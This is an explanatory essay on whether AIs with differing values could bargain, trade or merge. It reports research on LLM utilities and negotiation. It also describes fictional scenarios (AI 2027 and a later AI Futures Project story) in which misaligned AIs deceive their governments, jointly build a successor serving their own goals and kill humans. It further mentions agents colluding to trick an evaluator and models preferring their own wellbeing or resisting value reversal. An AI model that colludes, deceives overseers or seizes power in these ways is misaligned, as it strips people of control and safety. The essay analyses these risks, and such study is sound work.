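Payment may not work at all if one side condemns a practice that is central to the other's values. This happens in *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a novella by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. A human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own conscious children and believe this is right. The Superhappies have abolished their own pain and share the feelings of others, so they find both the Babyeaters' practice and ordinary human suffering intolerable.

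The Superhappies, who have by far the best technology, propose to combine the goals of all three species and compensate each one for what it gives up. The Babyeaters would eat their children only before the children became conscious. Humans would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. The Superhappies would learn to want more complex pleasures, acquire a sense of humour and make art that humans enjoy. To compensate the Babyeaters, the other two species would have extra infants and eat most of them shortly before they became conscious.

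Under this offer, every party adopts some of the others' values, including the strongest. The human commander finds it remarkably civilised and admits that it is more generous than anything his crew had planned to offer the Babyeaters. In one ending, humanity accepts. A quarter of the crew kill themselves when they learn the terms, and the commander fears he will no longer be quite himself. In the other ending, members of the crew overrule him and blow up a star to cut the aliens off from Earth. Fifteen billion people live on a planet orbiting that star, and most have no time to escape.

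One reason to refuse the offer is that the compensation may be too small. A reader of *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter that contains the offer, objected that the Superhappies' art and jokes are worth almost nothing to the other species, and that people value their identity far more than overall utility. If so, the terms are better for humans than losing a war, but much worse than being left alone.

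A value may also resist compromise because other values depend on it. The commander argues that people who didn't hurt when others hurt would be less like the people they want to be. If human sympathy or love depends partly on the capacity for pain, removing pain would also damage values that the Superhappies meant to leave alone.

The humans also expect to approve of the change afterwards, even of eating infants, but that approval gives them no reason to accept it beforehand. Tomasik's example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, even though he would be glad to kill after taking it. Any sufficiently thorough change of values would produce this approval, whether the change was good or bad.

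Some readers didn't think humanity should refuse. One couldn't think of a better solution than the Superhappies' proposal. Another suggested switching pain off by default but letting people turn it back on, which would protect children, who have not chosen to suffer, without taking the choice away from adults. Growing up also changes people's values greatly, yet few think of it as a kind of death.

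A commenter also asked what would happen to the Superhappies if they kept meeting new species and changing their values for each one. If they kept 90 per cent of the weight on their current values in each bargain, their original values would have about 35 per cent of the weight after ten bargains. A paperclip AI could accept this if each merger brought in enough resources to increase the total number of paperclips. An agent that wanted to remain the kind of agent it was would object even if it gained resources every time.

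### Is part of a value worth part of the whole?

An agent that doesn't mind being changed may still get very little from a compromise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a claim he calls value fragility. The claim is that if two agents' values would still differ slightly after each had reflected and made them consistent, and a future is optimised very intensely for one agent's values, the other agent should expect that future to contain little of what it values. Carlsmith does not treat this as established and would like more rigorous work on when it is true.

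Fragility matters for partial adoption because the stronger AI will pursue the agreed description of the weaker AI's goal. A description of a thumbtack might specify its shape and material but not its size. The omission would hardly matter in an ordinary factory, but an AI trying to make as many thumbtacks as possible would make microscopic ones. The thumbtack AI might consider these worthless, even though its goal had received the agreed weight.

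Carlsmith thinks this kind of failure usually requires fairly extreme optimisation, since moderate efforts to achieve similar goals tend to have similar results. He also warns against relying too much on paperclips as an example, because human values and paperclips differ by much more than "slightly".

Having many powerful agents doesn't necessarily help someone whose values none of them share. If three AIs divide the universe to make paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, a person who values none of these is no better off than if one AI had filled it with paperclips. Carlsmith notes that people often expect a balance of power to make value less fragile, but he has not found a strong explanation of why it would.

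One way to reduce the danger is what he calls niceness, which means caring to some extent about how well things go by another agent's values. In partial adoption, the stronger AI could aim to produce whatever the thumbtack AI would value after reflection, instead of following a fixed description of a thumbtack. The stronger AI would then have a reason to correct the mistake about size, but would need an accurate model of the thumbtack AI's judgement.

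Even if a value is described perfectly, satisfying it 40 per cent of the way may not achieve 40 per cent of its worth. It does for an AI that values only the number of paperclips. But Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* suggests that the value of the future may be better represented as the product of many factors, such as how much freedom or happiness it contains. A very low score on one factor would then remove most of the value, however high the other scores were.

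Suppose a party's goal has ten such factors, each scored from 0 to 1, and a region's value is the product of its ten scores and its share of the universe.

| What the party gets | Value |
|---|---|
| All ten factors in full, in 40% of the universe | 0.40 |
| Every factor at 80%, throughout the universe | 0.11 |
| Nine factors in full and one at zero, throughout the universe | 0 |

A party with this goal should prefer satisfying all of its values in part of the universe to satisfying diluted versions of them everywhere. It could accept a merger if the successor set aside a region for its complete goal, or found a hybrid good that satisfied all ten factors. The Superhappies' offer instead changes part of every species' way of life everywhere.

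A small share of the resources can satisfy some values more than proportionately. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* calls a moral view "easygoing" if it regards a wide range of futures as close in value to the best feasible one, and "fussy" if it doesn't. Someone with an easygoing view might get 90 per cent of what they want from a few per cent of the resources. But *No Easy Eutopia* finds it surprisingly difficult to specify an easygoing view, and concludes that most plausible views seem to be fussy.

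### Would trade lead to a near-best future?

In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this reasoning to the long-term future. They suppose that a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, weighted by power, comes to hold the correct moral view. This minority wants to use most of its resources to do good and can bargain with everyone else. They ask whether trade would then be enough to make the future nearly as good as it could be.

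In the most hopeful example, most people have common-sense values that a flourishing Milky Way would satisfy, while a smaller group wants as much total well-being as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way and the smaller group takes every other reachable galaxy. Each group gets a future very close to the best possible by its own standards, even if one is much weaker than the other.

Forethought expects superintelligence to remove many of the obstacles that prevent such trades today. It could make contracts impossible to break and deals easier to find and negotiate. Groups would still have reasons to trade if they wanted different places or materials, or differed in patience or attitudes to risk.

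According to the essay, compromise is much less promising between views that are linear and non-discounting, meaning that each extra galaxy is worth as much as the last, however distant it is in space or time. If each view also has a very specific best use of resources, a hybrid good is unlikely to be much better for either side than keeping its own share. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs have goals of this kind. Tomasik sees more room for trade, because paperclip makers would need planets rich in iron and carbon, while people who wanted to simulate happy minds would need stars for energy. An AI that could easily convert any material into any other would have less reason to make such a swap. Two AIs with linear goals could still gain by avoiding war, but that gain is separate from any they might get by trading shares they already hold securely.

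Having similar values may make trade less useful. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia mainly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob want the same resources for incompatible purposes, since nobody can worship both gods at once. Either of them would probably gain more from trading with Claudia than with the other.

Linear views may also become more common, because reflection might lead more people to adopt them and because people who are already very rich may turn to things they can never have enough of, such as a collection of galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists' share of the people with roughly linear preferences will be about ten times their share of the population. If one person in a thousand is altruistic, that would be only 1 per cent.

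### How threats could undo the gains

Bargaining also lets people threaten one another, and carrying out threats could destroy more value than trade creates. Suppose that, on someone's moral view, a unit of resources spent on bad things does ten times as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good. If 5 per cent of all resources went to carrying out threats, the total value would fall from 100 to 95 − 50 = 45. At 10 per cent, the total would be 90 − 100 = −10, which is worse than an empty universe.

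Forethought considers how good the future would be, according to different moral views, if a small but meaningful share of resources went to carrying out threats. A view is bounded if it sets a limit on how good the future can be. A bounded view aggregates goods and bads jointly if it adds them up before applying the limit, and separately if it limits the goods on their own.

| If the correct moral view is | A near-best future through trade is |
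|---|---|
| Bounded, with joint aggregation and bads that don't weigh much more than goods | Likely |
| Bounded, with joint aggregation and bads that weigh much more | Unlikely |
| Bounded, with separate aggregation | Unlikely, and the total may be zero or negative |
| Unbounded, with bads that don't weigh much more than goods | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is unusually compatible with others |
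| Unbounded, with bads that weigh much more | Unlikely |

If society could prevent such threats, only the linear views would still miss out on a near-best future. But MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that all groups would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that it would last. Even if no one carried out a threat, people with the correct view might lose most of their resources to extortion, because they may be less willing to make threats themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that they have not studied threats in depth.

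Trade could also fail if only a few people hold power, because the correct view is then less likely to be represented in the bargaining. It could fail, too, if a majority bans things that a minority values highly. In a summary of his essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill compares such bans to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might regard as bans on the best experiences money can buy.

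Bargains may also be easier to reach early. If people struck a deal now, many might get most of what they want from goods they would soon have enough of, and leave the remaining resources to others. Once they were very rich, their remaining wants might be linear, meaning that they would value each extra unit of resources as much as the last, and much harder to satisfy. MacAskill considers trade between people with different values the most likely route to a near-best future, but his best guess is that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is about 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be.

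## Do present AI systems have values that could be combined?

The formulas for combining two AIs' goals start from a utility function for each AI, but today's most capable systems don't come with one. They are neural networks, mostly large language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the model's outputs score well. Engineers choose the training data and the scoring, but they don't write down a goal that another AI could copy.

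### The missing utility function

Some participants in forum discussions of Dai's work have objected that AIs seem increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions. One argued that, if so, saying AIs could merge their utility functions is hardly better than saying humans could merge theirs.

The same participant compared AIs reading each other's source code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. The same neural network code could run a model with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of making thumbtacks. Only the parameters would differ, and researchers still understand little of what individual parameters do. An AI could copy its rival and run the copy in test situations, but the participant expected that containing another capable AI during testing would be as hard for AIs as it is for humans.

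Dai replied that AIs don't need to write down their utility functions. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode those functions, then optimise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. He conceded that they would probably still have to look inside the networks to decide the weights, because a simple average would favour whichever function used the larger numbers.

An AI's values might be too entangled with the rest of its network to isolate. Dai expected AIs with separable values to outcompete such an AI, even if they were slightly less intelligent, because they could merge and so coordinate better. Two of them could each be 10 per cent weaker than a rival and still overpower it together. But the first AI with separable values would have no partner to merge with, and AIs that can't merge can still form alliances. The argument also fails if keeping values separable makes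 an AI much less capable.

Dai thought that AIs which repeatedly improved themselves would probably end up with a stable, explicit representation of their values, because this would protect them from drift and manipulation. Even without one, he thought, two AIs could negotiate and build a successor whose values were a compromise between theirs. The closest human equivalent he could suggest was having and raising children together, which he expected to be much harder. He thought AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximisers, would have an advantage both in representing their values explicitly and in building such a successor, and he called this bad news.

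AIs that negotiate a successor don't need a formula, but each still has to know its goal. An AI that couldn't state its goal would have to judge each proposed successor by examples of how the successor behaves. It might approve a design that did well on every example but badly in situations nobody had thought to include.

Another participant objected to the assumption that AIs will suddenly gain a full ability to coordinate. The participant argued that present AIs can't merge, that different AIs will coordinate to different degrees, and that the ability will improve gradually. Power would then become concentrated gradually too, so people could see the harm and respond before it became extreme. The participant expected humans to hand over control when AIs coordinated only modestly better than people do. The reply was that gradual improvement could still end with advanced AIs acting as a single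 agent. Both claims can be true, since the reply is about where the process ends, not how much warning people would get.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

A network could behave as if it had a utility function even if nobody can find one inside it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They had the models repeatedly choose between two outcomes, swapping the order to reduce its influence on the choice.

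The researchers then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the model's answers as well as possible. The predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts the gap between the two utilities into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

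Utility functions fitted the preferences of larger models better. Their preferences were also more transitive, meaning that they less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. When answering open questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

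Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the networks by training a linear formula to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity while it processed the outcome's description. In larger models, the formula predicted choices almost as well as the utilities they had fitted directly. This somewhat supports Dai's idea that AIs could isolate the relevant parts. But being able to predict a utility from a network's activity doesn't show that the network uses that utility to make decisions, or that anyone could extract the relevant part and run it in another system.

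A curve of the form U(N) = a ln(N) + b often fitted the choices very well for quantities of a good, such as the number of lives saved. On this curve, going from 10 to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. Such diminishing returns would make compromise easier if the curve described what a model would do with real resources. The researchers also used the curves to calculate exchange rates. They estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it may deny any such preference if asked directly.

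### Changing the question

These results come from a narrow kind of question, and other formats can give different answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five leading models questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the full text of an answer, often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. Khan et al. also report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. A forced choice can make a model appear to rank two outcomes when it has no preference between them.

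Sensitivity to wording also varies between models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models' choices between short-term and long-term options under eight framings. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others barely changed.

Averaging over many wordings can reduce this problem, but the fitted utilities may still fail to extend to new outcomes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote a set of seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable. A set about a threatened species, for instance, might range from a slightly slower decline to full recovery. They kept 100 sets after checks by people and another language model, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model with coherent values should choose a better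 version at least as often as a worse one.

Across 16 model configurations, the choices followed this rule all the way up the ladder in 59.5 per cent of comparisons on average. The rate ranged from 10.1 per cent, for a model that had not been trained to act as an assistant, to 80.1 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time.

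One small dip counts as a failure on this test, even though most models' choices moved broadly in the right direction. But a model passes if its choices never change, for example because it rejects every version of an outcome. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, yet its choices showed a reliable upward trend in only 58 per cent of comparisons, the lowest proportion of any configuration.

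Small inconsistencies in a parent AI's choices could cause trouble in a merger. A successor that searched very hard for the highest-scoring outcome might find one that scored well only because of an inconsistency.

Ajayi and colleagues did not find that larger models were more coherent. With reasoning on, the mid-sized version of GPT-5.4 scored 74.3 per cent and the full-sized version 58.6. Reasoning made more difference than size, raising the smallest version's score from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent. If this pattern holds, more capable AIs won't necessarily have values that are easier to combine.

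### Do the preferences guide behaviour?

If a weaker AI accepts a place in a stronger AI's values, it needs those values to affect what the stronger AI does. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. Models were more likely to pick the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all preferred questions that called for the kind of abstract reflection they wrote when free to choose a subject.

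More capable models had stronger preferences, and their choices between questions formed fewer cycles. The evidence was weaker for choices between work tasks. Some models tended to pick whichever option was in a particular position, and when the researchers excluded the models that did this strongly, capability and cycles were no longer clearly linked. Wang and colleagues measured cycles among a fixed set of options, while Ajayi and colleagues changed the options, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

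Choosing a task is a smaller commitment than working towards a goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.

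Judges who couldn't see the promises preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of the time. The promised consequences also had some effect, because when winning would fund something harmful, the models' entries beat those written with no promised outcome only 40.5 per cent of the time.

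A fitted utility function can therefore predict a model's answers very accurately but reveal little about what the model will work toward. Suppose the paperclip AI adopted a value for thumbtacks that appeared only when someone asked it to compare outcomes. The thumbtack AI could inspect those answers, find exactly the agreed weight on thumbtacks, and hand over its resources without getting anything in return.

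### How different are the models' values?

Present models may also disagree too little to test compromise well. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' fitted utilities became more alike as the models grew, which they tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. Wang and colleagues found that pairs of models typically ranked types of question similarly, with a correlation of about 0.79. For types of work, the correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.6.

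AIs with similar preferences can still have conflicting goals. In the *Utility Engineering* experiments, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Two models that each valued their own wellbeing most would have much the same preferences, but could compete for the same resources.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked how models would rate futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to the reversal of strong preferences. But the question didn't offer the models anything in return, whereas a merger would. The researchers say their results do not show present models actively resisting changes.

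People can already change a model's measured preferences. In the same study, the researchers rewrote a model's utilities to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly with members based on US census data. The change reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios. The model took on a group's combined preferences, as in partial adoption, but did not negotiate over them. Given Zhou and Ackerman's results, it is also unclear how far such a change would affect behaviour outside the choices used to measure it.

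### Language models as negotiators

Researchers have more evidence on how models bargain than on whether they have values to bargain over. In bargaining experiments, the models usually act as buyers, sellers or traders with interests the experimenters assign. For both sides to do well, each has to trade what it values less for what it values more, as the paperclip and thumbtack AIs do when they swap regions.

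*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found that models understood the other side's interests but did not reliably use that knowledge. When told what its partner wanted, a model considered this early in its reasoning and offered concessions on those points, but it did not consistently ask for something it valued in return. The final deals depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring each agent to state what it wanted in exchange for a concession made individual offers look more strategic, but did not make the deals more efficient.

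*From Chats to Markets* (2026), which tested models on 160 negotiation tasks, supports the same conclusion. The models reached agreement easily, but even the best of them, a Claude model, came close to a Pareto optimal deal only 21.2 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 14.5 per cent of the time. Both reached deals that were close to optimal and reasonably fair in between 8 and 9 per cent of cases, under a fairness standard that would allow a split as uneven as about 72-28.

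A merger negotiated this badly could waste much of what it was meant to save and favour whichever side made the boldest first demand. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) put humans, language models and agents that calculated their best move into the same trading game. The language models were cautious and accepted most offers, while the calculating agents pushed for as much as they could get and often refused them. These are weaknesses of present models in particular settings, and better training might remove them.

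### Reading a program instead of a mind

Language models can read and write computer code, so they can make commitments of the kind Tennenholtz described without exposing their own parameters. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could predict what a program would do. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84.2 per cent of the time after they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

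In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that could read the opposing program before playing. After each match, the agents could study the other side's code and write a new program. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and a third group to deceive where it helped. All three types scored best against the agents that avoided deception, though the other two types exploited those agents only moderately.

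The researchers then simulated what would happen if the more successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest agents or the deceptive ones could end up as a stable population. In a game where agents collect coins on a grid, those that simply maximised their score replaced both types.

The programs used their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. Agents instead rewrote their programs between matches in response to earlier ones, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple rules for cooperating when the opponent had cooperated. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play, which wouldn't help two AIs that could make only one irreversible deal. Reading a short program is also far easier than finding a goal in billions of parameters, and an agent can show an honest program in one game while hiding its wider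 aims.

AIs may not need to see everything about each other to cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) considers programs that have only partial information about each other. For example, one AI might be able to question another without seeing its parameters, or might know only that both came from the same company. In the paper's experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation and made it more likely to spread. The players were formal programs with fixed rules, so we can't infer from the results how much two language models could learn about each other's values. The paper also cites a 2026 report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, on OpenAI agents that worked together to trick an evaluator. This is evidence of coordination among one developer's agents, but not of a bargain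 between AIs with conflicting values.

### Averaging two models

Engineers already combine models that they have trained for different goals. To make a single model both helpful and harmless, they can train it on a weighted sum of two rewards, or training scores, one for each goal. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) explains that maximising such a sum gives a Pareto optimal result when both weights are positive. This method applies the formula from Harsanyi's theorem to training scores. However, each new pair of weights requires another training run.

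Rame and colleagues introduced a cheaper method in *Rewarded soups* (2023). Engineers train one model for each reward and then average the models' parameters. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two lists of parameters, the combined model has

θ = w × θ₁ + (1 − w) × θ₂.

If w is 0.6, a parameter that is 2 in the first model and 7 in the second becomes 4. The engineers can try another mix by changing w, without further training.

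Averaging parameters is not the same as averaging goals, because averaging two models that behave identically can produce one that behaves differently. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by two parameters, a and b. If one model has a = 1 and b = 4, and another has a = 4 and b = 1, both multiply their input by 4. Their average has a = b = 2.5 and multiplies its input by 6.25. In practice, averaging works best when engineers have made both models by adjusting the same original model, because their parameters then tend to play similar roles. Two AIs with different designs couldn't average their parameters at all.

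*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) compared averaged models with models trained directly on the desired mix of helpfulness and harmlessness. Averaging came closer overall to the directly trained models than picking the nearest ready-made model did. But when helpfulness had 90 per cent of the weight, the averaged model scored well below the directly trained one on helpfulness. These results come from a single training run. In *Bone Soups* (2025), Xie and colleagues first train models on uneven mixes of the rewards, then correct for the unevenness when they average the models.

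The result resembles a merger because one system replaces two specialised ones and reflects some of what each was trained to do. But engineers or users choose the mix. The original models don't propose a weight, have no disagreement point and can't refuse. The method also doesn't guarantee that the combined model does better on each reward than some fallback would. A 2025 method called MOPO comes closer to a bargain in this respect. According to *MAVIS* (2025), which reviews several of these techniques, MOPO improves one objective without letting any other fall below a threshold, though engineers set up that protection too. A model may also have learned to earn a training reward without coming to value what the reward was meant to measure.

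### Which steps have researchers observed?

Experiments have reproduced separate parts of a merger, but people usually made the decisions that the AIs would have to make. None had two AIs with rival values of their own agree on a combined goal and carry it out.

| Step in a merger | Closest thing observed | Not observed in these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Identify each AI's goal | Utilities that predict choices between described outcomes | A utility function that reliably predicts what a model will work for |
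| Agree on terms | Models making deals over interests that experimenters assigned | Models bargaining over their own values |
| Check the other side | Models predicting what short programs will do | One model verifying another's values from its parameters |
| Create the combined system | Engineers averaging models or training on several rewards | Two models designing and building a joint successor |
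| Hand over control | Nothing comparable | Models giving up their resources to a successor |

Existing methods would allow a closer test. Researchers could train two models towards different goals, check that each pursues its own goal, and let them negotiate the rewards for training a third. They could then measure whether the third model served both goals better than the original two did separately. This would test the first four steps on a small scale, but the researchers would still enforce the deal.

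## Would human values get a share?

A settlement between powerful AIs would affect people whether or not they took part in it. If one of the AIs shared human values, it could bargain on people's behalf. Otherwise people would have to bargain for themselves with AIs that might be able to take whatever they wanted.

### When an AI bargains for people

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes the first situation in detail. It is a fictional history of the near future by a forecasting group. By the end of 2027 in the story, three AIs matter most. Elara-3, built by an American company, largely shares its developers' values. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and they care little about people. The two have gained control of weapons in several countries, but they estimate their chance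 of taking over the world at only 10 per cent.

The two misaligned AIs contact Elara-3 and propose a settlement. They have little interest in Earth, so Elara-3 can keep it. After some negotiation, Deep-2 gets 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 per cent, and Elara-3 will manage the other 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House, which decides to go ahead.

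If shares followed the odds of winning, the two misaligned AIs would get about 10 per cent of space between them, not 75. In the scenario, Elara-3 settles for so little because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and because, like the people it represents, it is risk-averse and prefers a small share to the risk of losing everything. Its rivals are closer to risk-neutral. They expect the United States to overtake them soon, so waiting would not keep them safe, and they value whole galaxies enough to risk destruction for them.

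Suppose Elara-3 assigns 80 out of 100 points to Earth and its people, and the other 20 to space, in proportion to how much of it Elara-3 gets. The deal gives it a quarter of space, so the deal is worth 80 + 5 = 85 points. Suppose also that it has a 90 per cent chance of winning a fight, but that the deaths would reduce the value of victory from 100 points to 90. Fighting is then worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 points, so Elara-3 accepts the deal.

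On these illustrative figures, Elara-3 would have accepted as little as 5 per cent of space. Its rivals expected about 10 per cent from a war, so they would have let it keep up to 90 per cent. The agreed 25 per cent is much closer to the least Elara-3 would have accepted than to the most it could have got.

An AI that cares about human lives gives its rivals something to threaten. AI Futures Project also points out that a misaligned AI can exploit any field in which attack is easier than defence, and can act without permission. An AI that represents people has advantages too. In the scenario, Elara-3 can use American computing power because people support it, and can more easily prove its good intentions because they are real.

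The settlement is mainly a territorial division, in which each AI keeps its own goals and gets a fixed share of space. It is also partly a trade, because the misaligned AIs give up Earth, which matters far more to Elara-3 than to them. Dai's point about human control is another reason to expect division when one party represents people, because an AI that has to let humans shut it down or change it may be unable to merge with one that doesn't.

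The three AIs jointly design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the split. It does not pursue a combination of their goals. Publicly, its job is to enforce an arms control treaty between governments. Only the three AIs and a few senior American officials know about the division of space.

Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the AIs need nearly a year to manufacture chips that can run nothing else. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 per cent of AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips. They then fit data centres with tamper-resistant devices that let auditors confirm no one is training AIs there, and gradually bring the centres back online. Inspectors also search for hidden data centres and biological weapons. The deal could collapse at any point until Consensus-1 is running on most chips, and the misaligned AIs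 stay ready to attempt a takeover if the deal collapses.

In the story the deal holds, and humanity settles the galaxies in its quarter of space. But Elara-3 serves the United States and its allies, not humanity as a whole. It helps them overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes, whose leaders had trusted Consensus-1 without being able to check what it would do. A human share negotiated by one country's AI may reflect only that country's values.

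### Whose values does the successor serve?

Consensus-1 first appeared in an earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). Scott Alexander, whose blog post made the values handshake widely known, rewrote the scenario's text to make it more engaging. The scenario has two endings, and Consensus-1 has a different role in each.

In the "race" ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned. They propose that a single successor, Consensus-1, replace them both. They tell their governments that it will want both countries to flourish, but they design it to serve their own goals. Both countries then replace their old AIs with it on all their chips, while international monitors watch.

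The American AI in this deal, Agent-5, had the single goal of making the world safe for its predecessor, Agent-4. According to a footnote, Consensus-1 therefore serves Agent-4's drives, such as doing impressive research and gaining knowledge and resources, along with the goals of Agent-5's Chinese counterpart. This is the kind of merger Dai described, and human values have no weight in it. In 2030, when people get in the way of its factories, Consensus-1 kills them with biological weapons. It keeps scans of their brains for possible study or revival.

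In the "slowdown" ending, the American AI, Safer-4, shares its developers' values and the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, does not. Safer-4 is stronger, so it gets most of space. DeepCent-2 hardly cares what happens on Earth and agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for an extra few per cent of resources. Consensus-1 only enforces this treaty, as it does in the 2026 scenario.

| Scenario | Parties to the deal | What Consensus-1 does | What people get |
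|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Two misaligned AIs | Pursues both AIs' goals | Nothing; almost all die in 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | One aligned AI and a weaker misaligned one | Enforces a treaty | Earth and most of space |
| AI Futures Project | One aligned AI and two misaligned ones | Enforces a treaty | Earth and a quarter of space |

In these stories, people get a share only when an AI that cares about them takes part in the bargain. Joint design protects the parties that can understand the design. In the race ending, people could see that the new AI was replacing the old ones, but they couldn't tell what it wanted.

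The replacement in *AI 2027* has the same safeguard as Dai's gradual transfer of resources to a joint successor. A side that breaks the agreement after replacing 30 per cent of its AIs has to fight that 30 per cent as well as all of its rival's forces. The treaty-bound AIs would also search for hidden data centres on their own side, which makes it riskier to hide any.

Neither scenario is evidence that AIs would strike such a deal. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it presents its story as one of many possible futures. It compares forecasting the strategy of superhuman AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. *AI 2027 Response* calls the cooperation between the American and Chinese AIs implausible, because one is much stronger than the other and negotiation would be difficult.

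The scenarios also aren't independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on both, and the later one takes Consensus-1 from the earlier. Its author tried other endings but ran into problems with them, and he doesn't know whether those problems reflect a fact about the world or a lack of imagination. He thinks the deal could plausibly fail, and says he had it hold largely because that was easier to model. Kokotajlo found the story a little too fast and too optimistic, and suggested that the United States might have kept racing and won everything.

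### Would the AIs' own laws protect people?

Even if no powerful AI shares their values, people might still be safe if the AIs obey laws. The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), in a passage that *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* quotes. He compares planning for a future with far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect their property. Hanson thought people could live for a long time on their savings in a very rich world if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to people.

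The AIs' own need for the law would protect people's property. Suppose 1,000 equally strong AIs own 99 per cent of everything and people own the rest. If the AIs seized the remaining 1 per cent and shared it equally, each would become about 1 per cent richer. But each might then fear being the next victim and spend 5 per cent of its output on guarding against the others. In that case, the AIs would do better to leave people alone, even if none of them cared about human welfare.

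Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves. If the 1,000 AIs became one, it could take the last 1 per cent without alarming any other AI. He concluded that, to the extent AIs can merge, working to preserve today's legal institutions would probably be futile. He also thought that even a successful retirement would waste most of what the universe could offer, since people would own so little of it.

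His reply depends on merger being practical, and nobody has yet observed AIs merging. But even AIs that stayed separate might keep laws among themselves that excluded humans. Kokotajlo compares them to the European colonial powers, which fought one another constantly and still divided up much of the rest of the world more or less peacefully. He imagines a Native American arguing that the laws that kept the peace among Europeans would protect his people too, if they registered as a nation and signed treaties. Kokotajlo writes that this person would have been disastrously wrong.

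He expects something similar from AIs with different designs, goals and owners, even if people have told them to compete. They might fight one another and still agree to exclude people from any settlement. The comparison shows that strong parties can limit conflict among themselves without extending the same protection to weaker ones, though it doesn't show that AIs would do so. The colonial powers, however, arrived from outside with their own laws, while AIs would start out under human law.

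### Can trade replace shared values?

A more optimistic argument builds on that difference. An AI might do what a person wants because it has the same values, or because the person pays it. A paperclip maximiser could take a job, do it well and spend its wages on paperclips. Both sides would gain without anyone having to give the AI human values.

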